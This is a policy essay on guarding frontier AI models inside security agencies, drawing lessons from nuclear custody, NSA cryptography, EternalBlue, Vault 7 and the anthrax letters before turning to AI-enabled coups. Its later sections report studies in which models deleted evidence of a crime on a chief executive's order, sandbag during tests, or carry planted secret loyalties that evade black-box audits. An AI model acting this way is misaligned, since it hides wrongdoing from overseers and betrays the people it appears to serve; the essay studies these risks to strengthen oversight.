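Abdul Qadeer Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory from 1976. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto promised him open-ended funding, freedom from outside pressure and direct access to the prime minister's office. From the late 1980s until 2003, Khan and his partners supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and gave Libya a bomb design. In February 2004 he confessed on television and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him. In 2008 Khan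 withdrew the confession and told reporters that the army had supervised a shipment of uranium-enrichment centrifuges to North Korea. The government denied it.

Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who used to work for the body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, blames weak oversight for A. Q. Khan's nuclear sales. (The two men are not related.) Pakistan had to buy nuclear equipment secretly abroad, so it freed A. Q. Khan's laboratory from ordinary financial controls and let it move goods without inspection, and he could use the same channels to sell. Authority over the programme was also divided between the president, the prime minister and the army chief, and A. Q. Khan had access to all three.

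Feaver says it is unclear whether A. Q. Khan benefited from neglect, deliberate blindness or active encouragement. Even Feroz Khan, who has a reason to defend the army, says that some of the civil and military officials who were supposed to protect the programme profited from the trade. It is therefore hard to believe that A. Q. Khan deceived everyone. That does not prove that Pakistan's leaders approved all his sales, and their role may have differed from one customer to another.

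After Musharraf became army chief in 1998, he brought the scientific organisations under a single military command, which later acquired a security force of about 20,000. The reform gave one institution clear responsibility for preventing another case like Khan's, but outsiders must trust the army to police itself.

### Nuclear practices that suit model weights

Khan's network is a closer precedent for stolen model weights than a missing warhead. Khan sold designs and expertise, which Pakistan still had after each sale, so a count of its weapons would not have revealed the sales. Investigators later found weapon designs on computers belonging to members of the network and could not establish who else had copies.

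The oldest nuclear practice, separating the people who store the weapons from the people who would use them, suits AI well. An agency could run a model on its own machines while another organisation controlled where the weights were stored and who could copy them. An analyst or a mutinous unit would then need help from people with different superiors to copy the weights. Pressure for quicker access steadily eroded civilian custody of the bomb, and the separation would have to survive the same pressure.

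Encryption is the nearest equivalent of a coded lock. The agency would encrypt the stored weights, and someone outside the unit would hold the key. This would protect a stolen disk better than a 1960s lock protected a captured bomb, because good encryption can resist years of attack. By contrast, when Ukraine inherited Soviet missiles in 1991, Russian missile experts estimated that it could gain operational control of them in nine months. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who copies them then no longer needs the key.

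Two-person control is practical for rare and dangerous acts, such as copying the weights or removing a model's safeguards. Agencies can also screen the people who work with AI systems, but screening has the same weakness against leaders as it does with nuclear weapons. The events of August 1991 show that whoever is meant to stop misuse also needs a communication line that the supervised agency cannot cut.

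### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear custody relies heavily on counting, which cannot rule out hidden copies of a model's weights. A self-destruct device would not help much either, since destroying one copy leaves the rest intact.

The nuclear practice of requiring approval for each use would not work for an AI model, because nuclear crews may go a whole career without a real launch order, while an agency would use a model all day. Suppose 10,000 employees each make 50 requests a day. If a second person spent one minute on each of the 500,000 requests, the agency would need more than 1,000 full-time reviewers, who would probably start approving requests without reading them. The agency would have to reserve human approval for the most dangerous uses and check the rest through logs and samples.

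Nuclear safeguards also need to prevent only one kind of act, and everyone would notice if they failed. By contrast, an official could use a model to search private messages for years without any visible sign. Strong security around the weights would not prevent this, because he might be allowed to use the model and misuse it only through the questions he asked. An agency that holds a model therefore needs to supervise its ordinary use closely, a task with no real counterpart in guarding warheads.

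A government can forbid private ownership of nuclear weapons with little harm to the economy. Forbidding private ownership of frontier models would take useful tools from hospitals, businesses and researchers. Wide civilian use makes the technology harder to contain, but it also lets people outside the agency study similar models and recognise what an official could do with one.

The lack of a check on the lawful commander is more serious for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a president who ordered an agency to use a model against political opponents could hope to keep it secret. A president could not hide a nuclear attack, and fear of the consequences provides some restraint even without a legal veto. Nuclear custody offers no tested method for preventing a president from misusing AI in this way, so the restraint has to come from people whom the president cannot simply command or dismiss.

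## Cryptography, cyber weapons and pathogens: agencies as both guardian and user

Security agencies use many dangerous technologies every day, unlike nuclear weapons, which states guard but hope never to use. The NSA recommends encryption to Americans and breaks encryption abroad. When it finds a flaw in Windows, it can report the flaw to Microsoft or exploit it. Army scientists grow anthrax to develop vaccines against it. An agency that reviews frontier models and also uses them is in a similar position.

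### The NSA's changes to DES

In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a single encryption method for the government's unclassified computer data. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA advised on it. Critics suspected the agency of planting a weakness in the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to scramble data.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) investigated the NSA's role in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and found no tampering. It also found that the NSA had persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key and had indirectly helped to develop the S-boxes, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Around 1990, two Israeli researchers published a powerful new attack, differential cryptanalysis, which DES resisted well. One of IBM's designers then revealed that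 his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. A declassified NSA history says that the agency helped IBM strengthen the S-boxes. If so, the agency's secret knowledge made DES safer for everyone who used it.

The shorter key, by contrast, weakened DES. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the 56-bit key in DES was 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had thus helped protect DES against a clever attack that anyone might discover, but left it open to a brute-force attack that only a rich organisation could afford in the 1970s.

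### Secrecy orders and research grants

By then, university researchers were publishing their own strong encryption methods. Martin Hellman of Stanford asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, and they refused to tell him, according to Stanford Magazine. In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that papers at its upcoming symposium might break arms-export law. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. The symposium went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers as a legal precaution.

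In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two private inventions: an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and a cheap voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle. After public protests it lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had approved Nicolai's order himself but blamed Davida's on middle managers, who had not realised that the material was already public.

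The NSA's account of that decision, which a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), shows the agency's two missions in conflict. The staff responsible for protecting communications saw no need for an order because so many similar systems were already public. The Operations directorate considered the scrambler dangerous and wanted the order. Inman sided with Operations, saying he preferred to err on the side of national security.

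The agency also tried to influence research through grants. In 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The House committee could find no law, policy or regulation that gave it this control. In August 1980 the foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund them itself. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared the agency might classify his work and end his funding if he objected. The foundation approved his grant that December, but required him to submit any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a decision.

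The NSA corrected some of this. Inman created a board of senior staff that had to approve any new secrecy order, and by 1980 the agency had only seven orders in force. But the House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

### Whether voluntary review worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of nine, including the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, only two of them chosen by the NSA's director, and did not have to comply with the outcome. Davida dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

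*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. The burden was light because the field had only a few dozen researchers and the NSA understood their work. But the agency was dissatisfied and worried that a "blockbuster" paper would reach a journal before anyone at the NSA had assessed it.

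A law review article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the system had failed. The system could not stop someone determined to publish. In 1989 Xerox withheld an encryption paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but someone with a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) reports that Inman later thought he should have worried less about damage to the NSA's spying and more about how soon the public could use the new methods.

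Voluntary review was therefore a reasonable way to settle small disputes, but it offered little protection against a breakthrough. The reported request in December 2026 that AI companies pause their work on encryption is similar, since a small field is again dealing with a single expert agency. But a professor in 1981 could ignore the NSA with little risk, whereas an AI company depends on officials who have already shut down one developer's models. The professor also had an appeals panel, and nobody has reported one for the AI companies.

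### Clipper and the export rules

In 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an NSA-designed chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the government listen with legal authority. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could listen alone. The NSA calls this kind of access "nobody but us", because it is supposed to keep everyone else out.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the government access built into the Clipper chip. The chip would not work unless it received a data field that investigators would need to find its key, but it checked that field with only a 16-bit code. A user could try up to 65,536 false fields until the chip accepted one, and then make encrypted calls that the government could not decrypt. Few people bought the chips, and the government soon gave up on them.

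Export rules also kept encryption weak. For much of the 1990s American companies could freely export only products with short keys, often of 40 bits, and many sold the same weak product at home. Foreign companies were free to offer stronger encryption. By the late 1990s the NSA itself supported looser rules, according to *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. Software continued to support the short keys for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could still trick many websites and browsers into using them.

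### The weakness in Dual_EC

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. The NSA designed Dual_EC to generate such numbers, and NIST included it in a standard in 2006. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible.

At each step the device holds a secret number, s. It calculates the point sQ and releases most of that point's x-coordinate as its "random" output. It then calculates sP and keeps that point's x-coordinate as its next secret. Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can multiply the output point by d:

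d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

This reveals the next secret, and therefore every later output. The device hides a little of each output point. But when it releases 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, an attacker has to try only about 65,000 possibilities (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*). As far as anyone publicly knows, Dual_EC is secure against an attacker who does not know d.

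Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this danger in 2007, but NIST kept Dual_EC. In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had sabotaged it. That December, news reports revealed that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products, according to Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014). RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that NIST removed Dual_EC from its draft guidance in April 2014.

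The NSA has never admitted that it kept d, the secret number that would give it a back door into the Dual_EC random number generator, but the circumstantial evidence that it did is strong. Michael Wertheimer, its former research director, wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting Dual_EC once the danger was known. A group of cryptographers replied in Notices of the AMS (2015) that he had never directly denied that a back door existed.

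The networking company Juniper used Dual_EC in its firewalls from 2008, with its own Q. In 2012 an unknown intruder replaced that Q with another in Juniper's source code. Anyone who knew the matching d could then decrypt private connections through the affected firewalls, some of which the federal government used. Juniper did not disclose the change until December 2015. Checkoway and his colleagues could not establish whether anyone had known the d for Juniper's original Q. But the intruder needed to change very little, because the product already contained a mechanism that worked as a back door.

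*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST's reliance on the NSA in cryptography is the closest parallel with present AI arrangements, because NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, will be in much the same position if it has to accept NSA test results that it cannot check. An agency with a conflict of interest can still give excellent advice, as the NSA did on the DES S-boxes, but the recipient has to be able to tell good advice from bad.

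### Deciding whether to disclose a software flaw

In the United States, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process governs whether an agency reports an unknown software flaw to the manufacturer or keeps it for spying. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the agency submits the flaw to an office at the NSA with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The office notifies other agencies, which have five working days to respond. If the agencies cannot agree, a board with members from about ten departments and agencies decides, by vote if necessary.

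The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work. Each year it reconsiders the flaws it keeps secret. The Commerce and Treasury departments have seats, so the agencies that want to exploit a flaw do not decide alone. But Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that some flaws never reach the board. Under the charter, these can include flaws that the government bought on condition of secrecy.

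The US government disclosed 39 software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in fiscal 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten of these had come up in earlier years, so the government had withheld them for a time. It did not know how many of the 39 flaws the manufacturers had fixed, and the public figures do not show how many other flaws it kept secret.

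AI is finding flaws on a much larger scale. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Companies can report such flaws without asking the board. But if the NSA's use of AI turned up only a hundredth as many, the board would have about 1,290 to consider, which is 33 times the number it disclosed in 2023 and too many to debate individually with any care.

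Keeping a flaw secret is also becoming less useful, because a rival with a similar model will probably find it too. Dudley reported in *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that in May 2026 Microsoft managers told engineers to treat the end of that month as the day the rest of the world would catch up with Mythos. This strengthens the case for disclosing flaws, which the NSA sometimes does. In August 2026 it warned about flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites.

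### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. An attacker could use it to take over a computer across a network without its owner clicking on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that the agency used it for more than five years and found it extraordinarily productive. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

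Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, by Europol's count. In England it disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate.

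The victims could have prevented much of this by installing Microsoft's patch, which had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. But if the NSA had reported the flaw years earlier, far fewer computers would still have been vulnerable. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home a huge number of classified files, but prosecutors never charged him with supplying the group.

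An agency that hoards a dangerous tool has to consider what happens if it loses the tool. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse resembles the NSA's hoard quite closely, although its purpose is to get flaws repaired. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* reports that the clearinghouse is preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. A security specialist quoted in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* warned that a central database would be an inviting target for foreign hackers. An agency faces a similar risk with model weights only once it holds its own copy. Losing that copy could be worse, because Microsoft could repair Windows but no repair would disable a stolen model.

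### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools and their documentation under the name Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped build such tools and had fallen out with a colleague and his managers. After the agency removed his administrator privileges in April 2016, he reverted part of the network to an earlier state in which he still had them. He then copied the backups and deleted logs of what he had done.

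The CIA discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks published the material, almost a year later. The agency's internal review estimated that Schulte had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that staff shared administrators' passwords, removable drives had no effective controls, and users could access old data indefinitely. It also concluded that if a foreign state had received the files and not published them, the agency might never have known. Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing child sexual abuse images.

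The CIA's programmers focused on building cyber weapons and neglected the security of their own network. An agency rushing to deploy a frontier model could easily do the same, and anyone with administrator access could then copy the model.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, and the FBI estimated the total damage at more than $1 billion.

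The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He was innocent, and in 2008 the government settled his lawsuit for $5.8 million. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same laboratory who had advised the FBI on the case. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the investigation, concluding that he had acted alone. It cited his unexplained late nights in the laboratory before the letters went out, and suggested that his motive was to revive support for his struggling vaccine programme.

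The scientific evidence pointed to a flask of spores in Ivins's care. Researchers identified four mutations in the spores from the letters and tested more than 1,000 samples from other anthrax stocks for them. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced each to that flask. But in February 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. The results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the case against him also rested on other evidence.

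If the FBI was right, locks and fences could not have kept the attacker out, because he was authorized to enter. After the letters, Congress required laboratories to register dangerous pathogens and the FBI to check everyone with access. Those checks look for things such as criminal convictions and commitment to a mental institution, and Ivins kept his access under them for years. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his medical records contained ample reason to disqualify him. He had given the army permission to see the records, but it had not followed up.

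Since 2013 federal rules have required laboratories to assess the suitability of anyone who will handle anthrax or other especially dangerous agents, and to keep monitoring those people afterwards. In 2009 a federal advisory board had warned against a national programme of this kind, partly because there was little evidence that such screening could identify a future attacker and because it might drive good scientists away. But better record-keeping was clearly necessary. When Fort Detrick counted its stocks in 2009, it found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database.

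The NSA already vets its staff closely, so the government side of the AI arrangements compares well with Fort Detrick in 2001. The companies that hold the weights are harder to judge. The pathogen rules cover both private and public laboratories, but no published federal rule requires AI developers to screen the staff who can copy a frontier model. Finding the culprit after a theft could also be harder than it was with anthrax. Investigators used mutations in the anthrax to narrow their search to one flask, but identical copies of a model's weights carry no such marks unless someone adds them before distribution.

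## How advanced AI changes the risk of abuse

Large-scale abuse of state power has usually required many people, unlike the anthrax letters, which the FBI concluded were the work of one person. Someone has to intercept the messages, read them, write the reports and make the arrests, and any of these people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a journalist. A leader who replaces these people with an AI system no longer needs their cooperation.

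### Why large abuses have needed many people

Refusal, delay and leaks limit a leader in different ways. An employee who refuses stops the work only if the leader cannot find a willing replacement. Delay allows time for a court ruling or an election. A leak can end a secret programme even if everyone else stays loyal.

People's decisions also depend on what they expect others to do. Soldiers in established democracies rarely join a coup, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal. Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable so that doubters give up.

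Needing many people's cooperation does not reliably prevent abuse. Many FBI agents knew about parts of COINTELPRO, but the program ran for about 15 years before burglars exposed it. Still, a leader who depends on thousands of people has to keep persuading, paying or frightening them.

### The arithmetic of keeping a plot secret

The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose each participant has a 2% chance of exposing a plot, and that each decides independently of the others. A plot of *n* people then stays hidden with probability 0.98ⁿ:

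- 100 people: 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%
- 5 people: 0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

A plot that needs 100 people usually fails because someone reveals it. If a leader could replace 95 of them with AI systems that never would, the plot would usually stay secret.

But colleagues in an agency don't decide independently. They have passed the same vetting, they share loyalties, and they have heard the same justification from the same lawyers. Suppose instead that there is an even chance of two situations. In one, the staff are close-knit and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing the plot. In the other, they are uneasy and each has a 3.9% chance. The average is still 2%, but the results change:

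- 100 people: (0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.961¹⁰⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 46%
- 5 people: (0.999⁵ + 0.961⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 91%

The large plot is now much more likely to stay secret, so cutting the staff helps the leader less. Nearly all the remaining benefit comes from the uneasy group, where cutting the staff raises the chance of secrecy from about 2% to 82%. The close-knit group already had a 90% chance of keeping the secret before any cuts. AI would therefore matter most to a leader whose own staff would object.

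How long a secret must be kept matters as much as how many people know it. If the 2% is a monthly risk, five people have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for one month but only a 30% chance of keeping it for a year. An AI system that finishes the work sooner also makes exposure less likely.

The calculation assumes that the machines stay silent, but whether they do depends on how their developers train them. Under the original assumption, the 95 missing people, acting independently, would expose the plot about 85% of the time. If copies of one model do their work instead and all react the same way, the model would need an 85% chance of exposing the plot to be as good a check. A plotter can also test the request on the model in private, which is far less dangerous than testing an illegal order on 95 employees, and then reword it or retrain the model if it objects.

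### AI workers loyal to an agency's leaders

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, and identify three risk factors: AI workers loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A system that does exactly what its owner wants could carry out a coup, so the argument does not depend on AI developing goals of its own.

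Davidson and his co-authors call an AI system's open obedience to one person or a small group "singular loyalty". A leader can ask for it without planning to abuse power. An agency director may want software that follows instructions without argument. A president can cite the constitutional role of commander-in-chief, and in a war few people will want to delay a system while lawyers settle what it should refuse. Good rules are also hard to write. A system that must obey both the law and the president needs a rule for when they conflict, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is.

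Human subordinates have their own duty to obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to give AI agents a similar duty, so that they would reject illegal actions even when those actions serve the people they work for.

In a security agency, loyal AI workers would be most immediately useful for surveillance. Suppose an analyst needs an hour a week to update a file on one person. Files on a million people would take 25,000 full-time analysts, any of whom might object or talk. If a model did the reading, the agency would need only enough staff to run the model. Forethought points out that governments also have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws rigorously against opponents and leave supporters alone. Much of this might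 be lawful, in which case controls against rogue use would not catch it.

### Secret loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users while it works for someone else. Forethought considers senior executives at AI companies the most likely to create such a system, because they have great power over how their companies build models. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also do so. If a company uses one model to build the next, a compromised model could pass on its loyalty, which might reach a government or army long after anyone thought to look for it.

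A security agency could be either the victim or the culprit when a model is secretly controlled. If an agency used such a model to decide which intelligence reports its director sees, the model could play down any report that would embarrass whoever controls it. Each time, this would look like an ordinary judgement about what matters. An official with custody of the weights could also alter the agency's copy and offer it to other departments, which might accept it because they trust the agency's classified tests. If the agency used the same model to check its own activity logs, the official would control those checks too.

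In April 2025, Forethought thought it would be very difficult to plant a loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because doing so took so much technical labour. That protection weakens as developers hand more of their research to AI.

### Exclusive access to decisive capabilities

A small group might not need an AI workforce throughout the government if it had far better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects such a gap to open partly between organisations, as costs rise and fewer can afford to compete, and partly inside them. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. As the models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict even their own employees' access, but a chief executive or president may be able to demand an exception.

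Officials who restrict a hacking model to themselves could use it against systems that nobody else can defend. If one company's AI had designed most of a country's military software, these officials might be able to break into most of it through a few shared flaws.

The 30-day American review of frontier models already gives officials some limited exclusive access. This is not a decisive advantage while several companies release comparable models every few months, but it would become one if a single model were far ahead and officials could use it freely during the review.

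### Automated forces

Intelligence agencies command few soldiers, so they would need automated weapons to supply the force for a coup. Forethought describes four ways this could happen. The military might design the weapons to obey one person, a developer might build in a secret loyalty, an attacker might hack them, or AI and robots might build a new force so quickly and secretly that nobody stops it. The army would not have to be fully automated. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the other forces stayed out.

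A signals intelligence agency is best placed to hack military systems. The NSA's director also runs Cyber Command, so one chain of command already has the people, the tools and a legitimate reason to study military networks for weaknesses. Such an agency could also help an ordinary coup that involves no robots, by breaking into military communications and making officers believe that everyone else had already accepted the new government.

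The risk factors reinforce one another. Obedient AI researchers could plant secret loyalties in later models. A secretly loyal model could do poor work for everyone except its master and hide its abilities during tests. Someone with exclusive access to the best model could use it to defeat the auditors.

### Whether current models refuse illegitimate orders

Experiments from 2026 give some idea of whether AI workers would refuse orders as people sometimes do. In the starkest one, described in *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional bank. An employee discovers fraud, goes to meet the chief executive, and writes to a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then tells the AI that he has taken care of the employee permanently, and orders it to delete the man's messages.

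Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model, and the model deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Four models never did: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2. A model tried to raise the alarm in only 16 runs, ten of them with GPT-5.2. In the other 39, the model neither complied nor helped the employee. A boss whose model refuses can try another model, whereas a clerk who refused such an order would still know about the crime and might tell someone later.

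This was one scenario in a company, with instructions that stressed profit and obedience, and developers have since released newer models. But *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) also found that managers' demands and financial incentives each caused AI agents to break regulations often. Under identical conditions, the most compliant model obeyed the rules 46 percentage points more often than the least compliant, so an agency's choice of model matters a great deal.

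*The Dictatorship Eval*, a March 2026 study by the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, used 138 scenarios to test how five models respond to requests that would help an authoritarian government or company. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Hall also gave the models routine programming jobs, such as fixing a fault in a database that scored citizens' behaviour, in which only the surrounding code revealed a repressive purpose. All five complied almost every time.

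The programming result is more worrying for an agency because officials are much more likely to ask a model to repair a database than to help them build a dictatorship, and the model may be shown only a small part of the system.

Scores on the direct requests may also overstate how reliably some newer models refuse. According to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of the requests in a later round of 20 models, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none. But Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had started using the test to train its models as well as to evaluate them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on similar questions, which is why Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

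A request can shift power without being openly authoritarian. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help taking power from someone else, and the models refused 23.6% of the time. They refused 13.8% of the time when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. A low refusal rate is not necessarily a failure, because the requests named no illegal means and competing for a promotion is normal. But the pattern suggests that models would refuse an official targeting one journalist less often than one targeting the whole press. The user's existing power made little difference to how often the models refused.

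False claims of authority can also mislead a model. In about 4,100 simulated investigations for Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card*, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse slightly more than the company's Opus 5, and it more readily accepted claims of permission that it could not verify. Inside an agency, where secrecy makes many orders hard to check, an official could exploit this by falsely saying that the director had approved the work.

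Even a model that recognises a crime may not report it. The same Anthropic assessment counts "unprompted leaking to expose wrongdoing" as undesirable behaviour. The company has good reason to be cautious, since a model can misunderstand what it sees and expose an innocent person or a legitimate secret. But a human employee can report a crime as well as refuse to take part, so a model that refuses without telling anyone is only a partial replacement.

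These tests also mostly use the versions of models available to ordinary customers, and an agency holding the weights could remove those models' refusals. Hall acknowledges that the test cannot measure what an official or company insider could do with special access. The results are therefore better evidence of how a model would respond to a junior analyst than of how it would respond to whoever controls the weights.

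### Whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

Researchers have built models with hidden loyalties to see whether auditors can find them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models of three sizes to serve one politician. If a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on those views. Otherwise, the models behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. When the researchers substituted another politician, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations.

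Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by questioning the models in five ways. Without the politician's name, they never found it, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. With the name, none of the five methods found it in more than 17% of attempts on any of the three main models. An automated auditing program that held longer conversations also failed without the name.

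An auditor could test each combination of possible beneficiary and trigger in turn, but 100 beneficiaries and 50 triggers make 5,000 combinations. Running 20 conversations for each would take 100,000 conversations.

Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations for signs of trouble. When about 12.5% of the data was tainted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were tainted. When about 3% was tainted, one of the three with the highest rating was. The model probably missed some tainted conversations in each sample, but an auditor needs only one to start an investigation. This defence fails if the auditor cannot see the data or if the culprit chooses what the auditor sees. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more skilled attacker might disguise the data.

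The study may overstate or understate the danger. Its largest model was much smaller than a frontier model, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in conversations unlike those used in training. The researchers did not examine the models' internal workings, where earlier studies have found signs of other hidden behaviour. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes narrow loyalties, which have a fixed trigger and action, from broad ones, in which the model decides when and how to help. Lamerton and Roger built a fairly narrow loyalty, but a system that helped with a coup over several months would probably need a broad one.

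Asking a model about its loyalties is not a useful test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to a country, and none disclosed its hidden behaviour when asked directly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that a deployed frontier model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this does not establish that anyone planted a loyalty. The paper describes detection as fairly promising, because a loyalty to a particular person gives investigators something specific to look for.

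### Objections and replies

Most soldiers, police officers and civil servants are still human, and a leader who wanted to dissolve the legislature would need many of them. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup by force is close. Davidson and his co-authors accept that their scenarios require AI well beyond what existed in 2025, and that some also require governments and armies to adopt it widely. But a leader does not have to replace everyone to abuse a surveillance programme. If the programme needs 100 analysts and 95 of them might object, replacing those 95 is enough, even if the army remains entirely human. The doubt is therefore weakest for secret surveillance, where little happens in public until someone acts on the results.

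Exclusive access is hard to achieve at present because rival companies and agencies also have powerful models. But Forethought argues that one developer could pull far ahead once AI automates AI research, and that the best systems may never be sold to the public. The companies are also less independent if the same officials control all their releases. The CIA, the FBI and the NSA could each act as a check on a disloyal director at another agency, but all three answer to the president.

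AI could help overseers too. An inspector general with a good model could examine every log entry instead of a small sample, and a legislator's staff could search thousands of documents for contradictions. This could improve oversight greatly, since audits have caught few of the abuses that nobody thought to look for. But overseers need access to the logs and a model good enough to analyze them, and the agency may control both.

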